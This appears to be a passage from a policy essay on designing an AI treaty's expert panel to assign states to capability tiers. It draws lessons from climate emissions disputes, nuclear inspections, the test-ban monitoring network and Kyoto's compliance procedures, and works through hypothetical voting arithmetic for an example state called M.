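Better sources would not satisfy every critic. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) argues that the panel's questions, such as how states should attract investment in AI, are political from the start. Before the panel reported, Danish (2026), who works at the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, asked it to work out how much value foreign companies extract from these countries' data. That paper, *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*, also warned that global averages hide much of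 what developing countries need to know.

For example, the panel's labour-market figures show that employment of young American workers in the most exposed jobs fell by roughly 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. The results from these two rich countries differ so much that neither is much of a guide to M.

### The emissions accounts of 1990

Climate negotiators had a similar argument over northern data before the climate convention existed. In 1990 the World Resources Institute, a research organisation in Washington, published a ranking of countries by their net greenhouse gas emissions. Brazil, China and India were in the top five, along with the United States and the Soviet Union. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi replied in 1991 with *Global Warming in an Unequal World*, which called the ranking a case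 of "environmental colonialism".

Agarwal and Narain worked largely from the institute's own emissions data but changed the treatment of oceans and forests, which absorb a large part of what people emit. The institute had credited each country with a share of this absorption in proportion to its emissions, so the biggest polluters got the biggest credit. Agarwal and Narain allocated it by population instead.

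The way credit for natural absorption is divided can change each country's share of net emissions. Suppose a rich country emits 70 units and a poor one 30, the poor one has 60 per cent of their combined population, and nature absorbs 40 units. Under the institute's rule, the rich country gets credit for 28 units and the poor one for 12, which leaves net emissions of 42 and 18, a split of 70 to 30. If the credit is divided by population, the rich country gets 16 and the poor one 24, which leaves 54 and 6, a split of 90 to 10.

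With the real figures, India's share of net emissions fell from about 4 per cent to almost nothing, and China's fell from nearly 7 per cent to less than 1 per cent. The share of all developing countries fell from just under half to about a third.

The institute had a reasonable defence, because its ranking covered only one year's emissions and so did not measure historical responsibility, and the same volume also ranked countries per head. Dividing the absorption of emissions among countries by population is also a moral choice, and no measurement can show that it is the right one. The same is true of the institute's rule, although it looked like simple accounting until someone in Delhi redid the calculation.

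Other parts of the dispute were factual and easier to settle. Agarwal and Narain objected that the estimate for Brazil relied on a year of exceptionally high deforestation. The figure for methane from Indian rice fields was also in doubt. An estimate for the US Environmental Protection Agency, based on measurements in other countries, was about 38 million tonnes a year. In 1991 Indian scientists led by A. P. Mitra measured emissions in India's paddies and arrived at about 4 million. Later inventories used similar figures.

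Under the 1992 climate convention, each government reports its own emissions using agreed methods. India therefore no longer has to rely on a table compiled in Washington for its emissions figures, though governments still argue about who should cut how much.

### Incomes in the IPCC's scenarios

Modelling teams, mostly in rich countries, produced the large collection of computer scenarios used in the IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions. Tejal Kanitkar, Akhil Mythri and T. Jayaraman, researchers in India, examined 556 of them in *Equity assessment of global mitigation pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (2024). They looked at sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia, West Asia and the rest of developing Asia, which have about 60 per cent of the world's people. In every scenario, average income per person in these regions was still below the world average in 2050. Their energy use also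 stayed far below that of rich regions. The researchers concluded that the scenarios limit warming partly by assuming that poor people remain relatively poor.

The IPCC's own summary had cautioned that most of the scenarios make no explicit assumptions about global equity. Modellers add that a scenario shows where emissions cuts are cheapest, which is a separate question from who should pay for them. If a solar plant costs less in India than in Germany, the model places it in India, but Germany could still finance it. Shonali Pachauri and colleagues made a version of this argument in *Science* in 2022, calculating how much money would have to flow between regions to make such investments fair.

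This reply is right about the models, but it doesn't address how politicians use the results. Ministers rarely read the caveat, and they can come to judge India's plans against a chart of "feasible" pathways. The income figures are also an input to the models, and moving money between regions afterwards does not change what the modellers assumed about growth.

The Indian team could find the assumption and make its case because the scenarios are in a public database at a research institute near Vienna, where anyone can download them and average the incomes. Replacing the assumption would mean producing rival scenarios, which is much harder because it takes a large model and a team to run it for years.

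### Intelligence in nuclear inspections

An AI treaty's inspectors might also receive secret information. Nuclear inspectors have had to decide what to do with such information since the early 1990s. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) may use information that member states give it, and the states with the best satellites and spies have the most to give.

In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency showed its governing board American satellite photographs of two sites in North Korea that appeared to hold undeclared nuclear waste. The agency asked to inspect the sites, but North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The photographs convinced most of the board, but North Korea could present the request as an American operation.

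Ten years later the United States gave the agency letters that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. Inspectors compared them with genuine correspondence from Niger's government, and in March 2003 the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the letters were not authentic. The agency could make that comparison because it had the letters, and a summary from an intelligence service would have been much harder to disprove.

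Iran's case fell between the two. In November 2011 the agency published evidence of past work on nuclear weapons and said that more than ten states had contributed information. It judged the material credible after checking it against interviews, satellite images and its own findings. Iran called the documents forgeries and complained that it had not received proper copies. In 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003. Many governments accepted this, but those that doubted it could not examine most of the originals.

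Inspectors can also lose trust by giving information away. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. States are likely to remember this when deciding whether to admit inspectors to data centres that hold trade secrets.

The panel would be wrong to refuse all intelligence, because a state that wants to hide a large training run won't announce it. Inspectors can use a tip to decide where to look without treating it as proof. If an American agency told the panel that M had a secret data centre, inspectors could look for the building, its power lines and its cooling equipment. A claim based on an intercepted phone call would give inspectors nothing that M's neighbours could examine.

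### The test-ban network

The organisation that monitors nuclear tests shares its data with every member. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not entered into force, but about 300 of its 337 planned monitoring stations and laboratories worldwide are already running. They record seismic waves, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive particles, and send the data to a centre in Vienna.

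The centre passes the raw data and its own analysis to any of the more than 180 signatory states that want them. The treaty leaves it to governments, not the centre, to judge whether an event was a nuclear explosion, so a government that distrusts the staff in Vienna can have its own scientists study the same signals. The centre also provides software and training to states with few specialists. When North Korea tested a bomb in September 2017, more than a hundred stations recorded it, and hardly any government disputed what had happened.

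States can still interfere. In August 2019 several Russian stations stopped sending data shortly after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site. Russia replied that sending data was voluntary, but every member could see when the stations had stopped.

An AI treaty could copy the sharing of data more easily than the sensors. An underground explosion shakes instruments in other countries, so no state can confine the evidence to its own territory, but a training run sends out no such signal. The nearest equivalents are purchases, power use and trade. For example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. An analyst in any country could check this gap with access to both sets of customs records.

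### Evidence that M could check

Governments stopped arguing about methane emissions from Indian rice fields once Indian scientists had measured them, but they kept arguing about how to divide the oceans' absorption of carbon dioxide among countries, because measurement could not settle which rule to use. A panel on AI should therefore expect good data to end some disputes, such as how many chips M has, but not others, such as whether a foreign company's chips on M's soil count as M's.

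In a dispute about facts, it helps if the raw data are open, others can repeat the method, and the state concerned has people who can repeat it. The main kinds of evidence about AI vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

| Evidence | Are the raw data open? | Can others repeat the method? | What M's analysts would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's list of clusters | Mostly, with sources for each entry | Partly, since some figures are guesses from power capacity | Time and local knowledge |
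| Public tests of open-weight models | Yes | Yes | Suitable chips and engineers |
| Secret tests | No | Only the scoring method | Access to the questions |
| Developers' records of training runs | No | No | Access to the company |

M could do most for itself in the first row. Its engineers would know whether a planned data centre had opened, and they could send Epoch a correction. For a secret test, the examiners could publish the questions after retiring them, so that M could at least check an old score.

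The last column is the hardest to satisfy. The UN AI Panel notes that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Even where a country has analysts, the money for their work often comes from abroad. For the *Global Index on Responsible AI*, Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) worked with partner organisations in Egypt, Jamaica and the Balkans, but Canadian and British public funds paid for it. M could consider such an index closer to its own view than one from California and still wonder what the funders wanted to know. A treaty could pay for analysts in states that have few, but M would also need to keep them, and a good tester of AI models can earn far more at a company abroad.

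### Western and frontier evidence

M complained that its panel leaned on Western specialists, and most of the evidence discussed here is Western too. But Western states and frontier states are different groups. Germany and Canada don't build the most capable models, while China, which is not Western, has gone from as much as five years behind the United States to a few months behind, according to the German broadcaster DW (2026).

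A panel that used both American and Chinese tests would therefore no longer rely on the West alone, but it would still rely on the two states with the most at stake in where the thresholds fall. Those states might check each other's exaggerations, as rival chemical makers do on TEAP, but they might also agree on a threshold that suited them both and caught M.

How easily outsiders can study each country's AI also depends on what they are studying. Chips and data centres are easier to study in the United States, because its companies publish accounts. Chinese models, however, are often easier to study than American ones. Many of China's best are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, while the leading American models are closed and outsiders can use them only on the company's terms. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on rented American chips without needing DeepSeek's permission, and a university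 in M with enough hardware could do the same.

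## How an AI treaty's expert body could be composed, and which states would accept it

Even if M could check the evidence, someone would still have to decide which tier the evidence put M in. How willing M was to accept that decision would depend partly on what M stood to lose. Other states would have quite different things at stake.

### What a finding would cost each state

Frontier states can hardly deny that they build the most capable models, so a finding that they belong in the top tier would not surprise them. They have more reason to fear the consequences of that finding, such as inspectors near their trade secrets, or limits they obey while a rival cheats.

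The United States already objects to a much weaker body than this. The UN AI Panel can't impose duties on anyone, but before the vote on its members the US delegate urged the UN not to regulate technologies that "will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Lauren Lovelace of the US mission said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, lists as a US position that no international body can impose centralised mandates that constrain AI. That objection isn't about who sits on the body, though it might carry less weight against one outside the UN that the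 United States had helped to design.

China voted for the panel and asked that it reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. China gave up nothing by doing this, so its vote is weak evidence that it would admit inspectors.

States close to a threshold have the most at stake in the finding, because crossing the threshold changes their duties. They could fear a wrong measurement, or a threshold that frontier states had set just low enough to hold back their challengers. India may be in this position, though it has not described itself that way. Its ambassador, Parvathaneni (2026), in *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*, called for "strict adherence to the agreed mandate" and geographically representative assessments, and warned the panel against prescribing policy. A government that holds this view might accept a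 panel that assesses AI but reject one that took on the power to classify states. A treaty that explicitly granted this power would answer the objection about the mandate, but only for states that had signed it.

States far below every threshold may not favour strong, independent experts, even though they mainly want the others held to their duties. Under the Kyoto Protocol, for example, only developed and former communist countries had emission targets, and a ten-member "enforcement branch" determined whether they had complied. The developing countries had no targets but still wanted political control over the branch. The Climate Action Network (2021) describes the right to appeal to the treaty's assembly as "a significant concession" to the Group of 77 and China. These countries may have expected to get targets later, or they may have trusted the assembly, where they had a majority, more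 than ten experts.

A state with little AI may also have duties under a treaty. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban unmonitored clusters of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a university in a poor country could own a cluster large enough to require monitoring.

The Group of 77 includes India as well as states far below any likely threshold, and it usually speaks together with China. Its joint statements therefore focus on what all these states can support, such as sovereignty and help with building AI skills, so they are a poor guide to how any one member would react to being reclassified itself.

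### Twenty seats for a hundred evaluators

Suppose 100 people in the world are qualified to judge whether a state has passed an AI threshold, and 80 of them come from three frontier states. The treaty's panel has 20 seats, and a finding needs three-fourths of the votes, or 15. These numbers are invented, but the problem would be similar with different ones.

If the panel's make-up matches the pool's, 16 members come from frontier states and can move M up a tier without outside votes. If the treaty reserves half the seats for other states, the frontier members need at least five outside votes. If it allows only two members of each nationality, as the UN AI Panel does, the frontier states have six seats and need nine outside votes.

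The last column of the table shows how much expertise each panel loses, assuming that outsiders are as skilled on average as the others, so that every fifth person in a ranking of all 100 is an outsider, and that each panel takes the best people its rules allow.

| How seats are filled | Frontier members | Outside members | Outside votes the frontier members need | Share of outside pool that must serve | Rank of least skilled member |
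|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the pool | 16 | 4 | 0 | 20% | 20th |
| Half reserved for others | 10 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 48th |
| Two per nationality | 6 | 14 | 9 | 70% | 68th |

All 100 are assumed to be qualified, so the 68th could still do the job. How much the difference matters depends on the task. Few people can design a test that a developer can't game, but many more can judge whether a documented training run passed a limit. The panel could also hire frontier evaluators as staff or call them as witnesses, which would retain much of their skill without giving them votes.

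The small outside pool is a more serious problem. If seven of the 20 outsiders declined or had conflicts of interest, only 13 would be left for 14 seats. The limit of two members per nationality also applies to outsiders, so if nine of the 20 were British, seven could not serve and the panel would be at least one member short. The outside members also could not all step down after one term, because only six people would be available to replace them.

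In return, M's government would get a finding that the frontier states could not have reached alone. How much it valued that would depend on which countries the outsiders came from. If ten reserved seats all went to Britain, Canada, Germany and Japan, M could still complain that its panel was Western.

The United States and China, as frontier states, would probably find the half-and-half panel easier to accept than the one with two seats per nationality. On the half-and-half panel, each side needs five votes from the other to reach a finding. With two seats per nationality, the 14 members from other states need only one frontier vote. The six frontier members can block a finding only if they all vote together, so no frontier state can block one alone.

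All of this assumes that members vote in national blocs, though they may not if they serve in a personal capacity. But a foreign ministry deciding whether to join the treaty will probably count the votes this way.

### Choosing the members

A government that has nominated an expert will find it harder to disown the panel later. But if only governments can nominate, as with TEAP, they can keep out their critics, and a panel that needs 14 of 20 people can't risk losing any because a ministry objects to them. Dignum, Dignum and colleagues (2025), in *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference*, proposed taking nominations from states, scientific organisations and the candidates themselves. That seems the best option, though a government may feel less bound by the panel if it did not choose the member from its own country.

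States could then elect the members one by one or approve a list. They elect members individually to the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf, whose 21 specialists review how far states' rights to the seabed extend. The United Nations' *Annex II. Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf* requires each member to win two-thirds of the votes. Individual elections let a state oppose one candidate, which Ukraine could not do when the General Assembly voted on the UN AI Panel. But they also let a majority reject every candidate from an unpopular frontier state, and they make it harder to balance skills and regions than if an official draws up a list. States could keep some control over the list if they could send back a single name with reasons and the official then had to propose someone with similar expertise.

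The seabed commission also has a quota of at least three members from each region. Unlike a target, a quota would let M challenge an unbalanced panel in advance, but it can also leave seats empty or fill them with weak candidates. In June 2022 states filled 20 of the commission's 21 seats, according to the United Nations' *Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf (CLCS)*, though the quota may not have caused the vacancy.

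A quota is probably worth this risk for determinations, but it should be set by the treaty's tiers instead of by region, since the Asia-Pacific group includes both China and Nepal. A drawback of a quota by tier is that M would lose its claim to a reserved seat when it moved up, but the treaty could let members finish their terms.

The panel would need a recusal rule for M's own nationals when it considers M. Their local knowledge would be useful, but M's rivals would distrust a finding that M's nationals had helped to write. The seabed commission does most of its work in groups of seven, which exclude nationals of the state under review and anyone who has advised that state on its claim. Those members can still take part when the full commission decides. An AI panel could be stricter and let nationals answer questions but not vote.

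Such a rule could backfire between rivals. If the panel judged China without its Chinese members but with its American ones, China might trust the result less than if everyone had stayed. Sending out both groups would be fairer, but on the panel with two seats per nationality it would leave 16 members, only two of them from a frontier state.

### Voting and dissent

If the panel needed consensus, one member under pressure from home could block a finding against their country. Deciding by simple majority would avoid that, but a state that lost by 11 votes to nine would have an easy reason to reject the result.

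According to UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005), the Kyoto Protocol's enforcement branch had to seek consensus first. If that failed, a decision needed three-fourths of the votes, including a majority of the members from countries with emissions targets and a majority of the members from countries without them. Members from countries without targets normally held six of the ten seats, so they could reach three-fourths with two votes from the other four members, but they needed a third to win a majority of that group.

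In the worked example, this double majority would give outsiders more power without reducing the panel's expertise. A panel of 16 frontier members and four outsiders could move M up only if three of the four outsiders agreed. But M could block the finding by winning over just two outsiders, and everyone would know who the four were. With ten members in each group, M would need to win over five. If there are enough qualified outsiders, combining the double majority with the reserved half would be safer.

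The body could publish the reasons of members who disagree, as TEAP does, but governments may then press their nationals to dissent. Publishing the reasons and the vote count without names would ease that pressure, although M could not then tell whether all the dissenters came from one side. Unsigned dissents still seem safer, because a member from an authoritarian state may not be free to disagree publicly with a finding her government wants.

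### Reply, appeal and the last word

Under Kyoto's rules, a country under review could see and comment on all the information the enforcement branch considered, and bring its own experts to a hearing, which was normally public. The branch then issued a preliminary finding, and the country could respond again before the final one. An AI panel could copy most of this, but it would struggle to show the country under review all the evidence if that included secret test questions or intelligence reports.

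The procedure was also slow. If each side used all its time, it took 35 weeks, or about eight months:

- three weeks for a first look at the case;
- ten for the country's written answer;
- four to hold a hearing;
- four for the preliminary finding;
- ten for the country's response;
- four for the final decision.

Eight months is a long time in AI, where Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. Finke also recommends that states be able to leave an AI agreement at four months' notice after extraordinary events, so M might leave before the panel had finished. Kyoto's faster track for disputes over access to carbon trading, which took at most 14 weeks, would suit AI better. M could start reporting its large training runs after the preliminary finding and take on more expensive duties after the final one.

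A country could appeal to the treaty's assembly only if it believed it had been denied due process. Three-fourths of the parties voting could override the branch, but they then had to send the case back rather than decide it themselves. The finding stood in the meantime. These limits kept states from voting on facts, but they left a country with no appeal if the branch had followed due process and still reached the wrong finding.

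Croatia tried to use a decision under the UN climate convention to raise its emissions baseline under the Kyoto Protocol. Kyoto measured emission cuts against a base year, usually 1990, when Croatia was part of Yugoslavia and got much of its electricity from coal plants in other republics. In 2006 the convention's parties let Croatia add 3.5 million tonnes to its 1990 emissions of 31.7 million. In November 2009 Kyoto's enforcement branch determined that this decision did not apply under Kyoto and that Croatia was therefore not in compliance.

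In its appeal, reproduced in UNFCCC's *Appeal by Croatia against a final decision of the enforcement branch* (2010), Croatia pointed out that five other former communist countries and Iceland had received flexibility that counted under Kyoto. It called the difference "a clear violation of the equal treatment principle". The enforcement branch had replied that equal treatment was outside its mandate. According to UNFCCC's *Withdrawal by Croatia of its appeal against a final decision* (2011), the parties discussed the appeal in late 2010 but did not finish, and Croatia withdrew it in August 2011.

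Croatia probably gave up because, as IISD reported, it could not take part in carbon trading until the branch restored its eligibility. According to Climate Case Chart, a database of climate litigation, Croatia's plan to regain eligibility included dropping its disagreement with the expert reviewers. Bangladesh, by contrast, got three more years of trade benefits from a political body in which no state objected. The comparison suggests that a finding is more likely to hold if it stays in force during an appeal and the state needs something that only compliance can restore.

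But Croatia may have complied without thinking the finding was fair. An AI panel should be allowed to consider equal treatment, because M's best argument may be that a similar country stayed in the lower tier. Croatia also hoped to gain from carbon trading, and a state with less to gain from a treaty can leave it. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, left the Kyoto Protocol in 2012.

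The last choice is who may overrule the panel. If all 193 UN members belonged to the treaty and voted, a three-fourths override would take 145 votes. The 134 countries of the Group of 77 would be 11 votes short, so even a bloc that large could not override the panel for a member on its own. A lower threshold would give M a better chance of an override, but it would also make it easier for states to exempt their friends. Finke would have an expert organisation propose the conditions for relaxing limits on AI and leave it to the parties to accept them. If agreement among all the parties seemed unlikely, a chosen subset could decide, and M would want to know whether it was included.

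Scher and colleagues would instead give the United States and China a veto each. The two states might not join without one, but it would make the panel's findings much less useful to everyone else, because the states that could do the most harm could reject any finding about themselves.

Kyoto avoided part of this problem because governments had already agreed on a list of countries with targets. An AI treaty could likewise name the frontier states, which would accept the strictest duties when they signed, and leave the panel to classify the rest. That would prevent disputes with the frontier states over their classification, but not later disputes over whether they were meeting those duties.

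### The Oxford proposal and its rivals

The most detailed plan for a UN panel, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), came from Oxford in spring 2025. It proposed a council of 40 states above a committee of 15 to 20 experts. The General Assembly would elect the council for three years, with three or four seats for each region and the rest open to all. By custom, the leading AI countries would always have a seat. The UN Secretary-General's office would take open nominations and draw up a list of experts for the council to approve. Nobody with current ties to industry or government could join the committee, though each of the four working groups beneath it could include up to three people from industry.

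The committee would write a yearly report. Any state on the council could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the text would take two-thirds of the council, or 27 votes. This is a sensible compromise for an assessment because it records objections without letting one state hold up the report.

Morse and colleagues did not design the plan for determinations, and it would work less well for M. If M had a council seat, it could add a footnote to the finding, but M's new duties would still apply. M would need the support of 26 other states to change the finding. About four in five UN members would have no council seat at any given time, and the proposal gives them no right of reply.

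M might also object to how the thresholds were chosen. In the proposal, the working group on capabilities and risks could suggest them, and Morse and colleagues recommend Britain's AI Security Institute as the group's vice-chair. The institute has relevant experience, but M would see a Western government's agency helping to set the thresholds. Banning committee members from having government ties would not remove that influence. Lall's own earlier finding that formal independence matters little is a reason for caution about relying on the ban.

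The main rival plan, from the Group of 77 and China, called for a plenary of governments and an elected bureau. M would have a seat in the plenary by right. If the plenary approved findings by consensus, as the IPCC's does, M could block its own reclassification, but so could every other state. If it voted by majority, M would at least be able to make its case to other governments. After giving up the plenary, the Group of 77 still listed "meaningful participation in nomination processes" among its priorities in August 2025.

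Some civil society groups worry more about companies than about governments. The Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition that includes the Indian organisation IT for Change, wants to keep industry-backed people off the panel, according to CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design*. That would change the national balance only modestly. If half the frontier evaluators in the worked example and a quarter of the others worked in industry, the frontier share of the pool would fall from 80 to 73 per cent, and only 15 of the others would remain for as many as 14 seats.

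Dignum and colleagues propose that an independent ethics committee oversee the selection and that the reasons for each choice be published. M could then see why each of the panel's 20 members was chosen. This would help M before the panel made a finding, but not afterwards.

The table compares what M could do under four designs. Kyoto's enforcement branch is the only one that has ever handled real cases.

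| Design | Before the finding | After the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford proposal | Vote on the list of experts, if on the council | Add a footnote or find 26 other votes, if on the council |
| Group of 77's plan | Help to elect the bureau | Block it, if the plenary needs consensus |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Join the Council's debates, if invited | Ask the United States or China for a veto, or use the treaty's dispute process |
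| Kyoto's enforcement branch | Help to elect the members, and answer the case in writing and at a hearing | Appeal over due process while the finding stands |

Kyoto's design looks the strongest for making a determination. It would give M several chances to correct a mistake but would not let M block a finding merely because it was unwelcome. States close to a threshold could accept that more easily than the draft by Scher and colleagues, and states far below it would have some assurance that others could not exempt themselves. The frontier states would give up the most, and the American statements suggest that the United States would refuse.

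### Training and paying analysts

Any panel with reserved seats would need more qualified people from outside the frontier states. If the treaty trained another 20 outsiders as good as the first 20, the panel with half its seats reserved would need a quarter of the outside pool instead of half. Its least skilled member would then rank 29th out of 120 instead of 48th out of 100. With two seats per nationality, the least skilled member would rank 41st instead of 68th.

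Developing countries have asked for this kind of help from the start. The Group of 77 wanted the UN AI Panel to offer fellowships or training, citing the IPCC's scholarships as a precedent. Danish, of the South Centre, wants the panel to argue for money and training so that developing countries can take a real part in AI forums.

Training alone would not keep people from leaving for companies abroad. A paid post at home, with enough computing power for serious work, would give them a better reason to stay. At a guessed salary of $300,000 a year, 20 posts would cost $6 million a year, about the price of 190 H100 chips in 2025. That is small compared with the cost of the data centres under inspection.

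Who funds the expert body also matters. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the members of the Executive Council fund the regular budget, so the United States and China would pay the analysts meant to check them. Dignum and colleagues recommend that a scientific panel receive either fixed yearly UN funding or small contributions from many states. An AI treaty could pay for its expert body from its common fund and give donors no say in hiring.

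All this takes years. A good computer science graduate might need three years before she could lead the evaluation of a frontier model, and by then the methods would have changed. Governments could save some time by starting before a treaty exists and by lending analysts to the institutes that already test models. Sending them to both American and Chinese institutes would make them less likely to all come home with the same outlook.

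The treaty could also phase in the reserved seats. If outsiders held seven of the 20 seats in the first term, the 13 frontier members would already need two outsiders' votes to adopt a finding. The outsiders' share could rise to half in the second term, when more people would be ready to serve.

That would be little help to M if the panel reclassified it in the first year. M would carry the new duties because of a decision by the panel with the fewest outsiders, while states reviewed later would get a more balanced panel. The treaty could compensate by letting any state reclassified in the first term ask for a fresh review once outsiders held half the seats.
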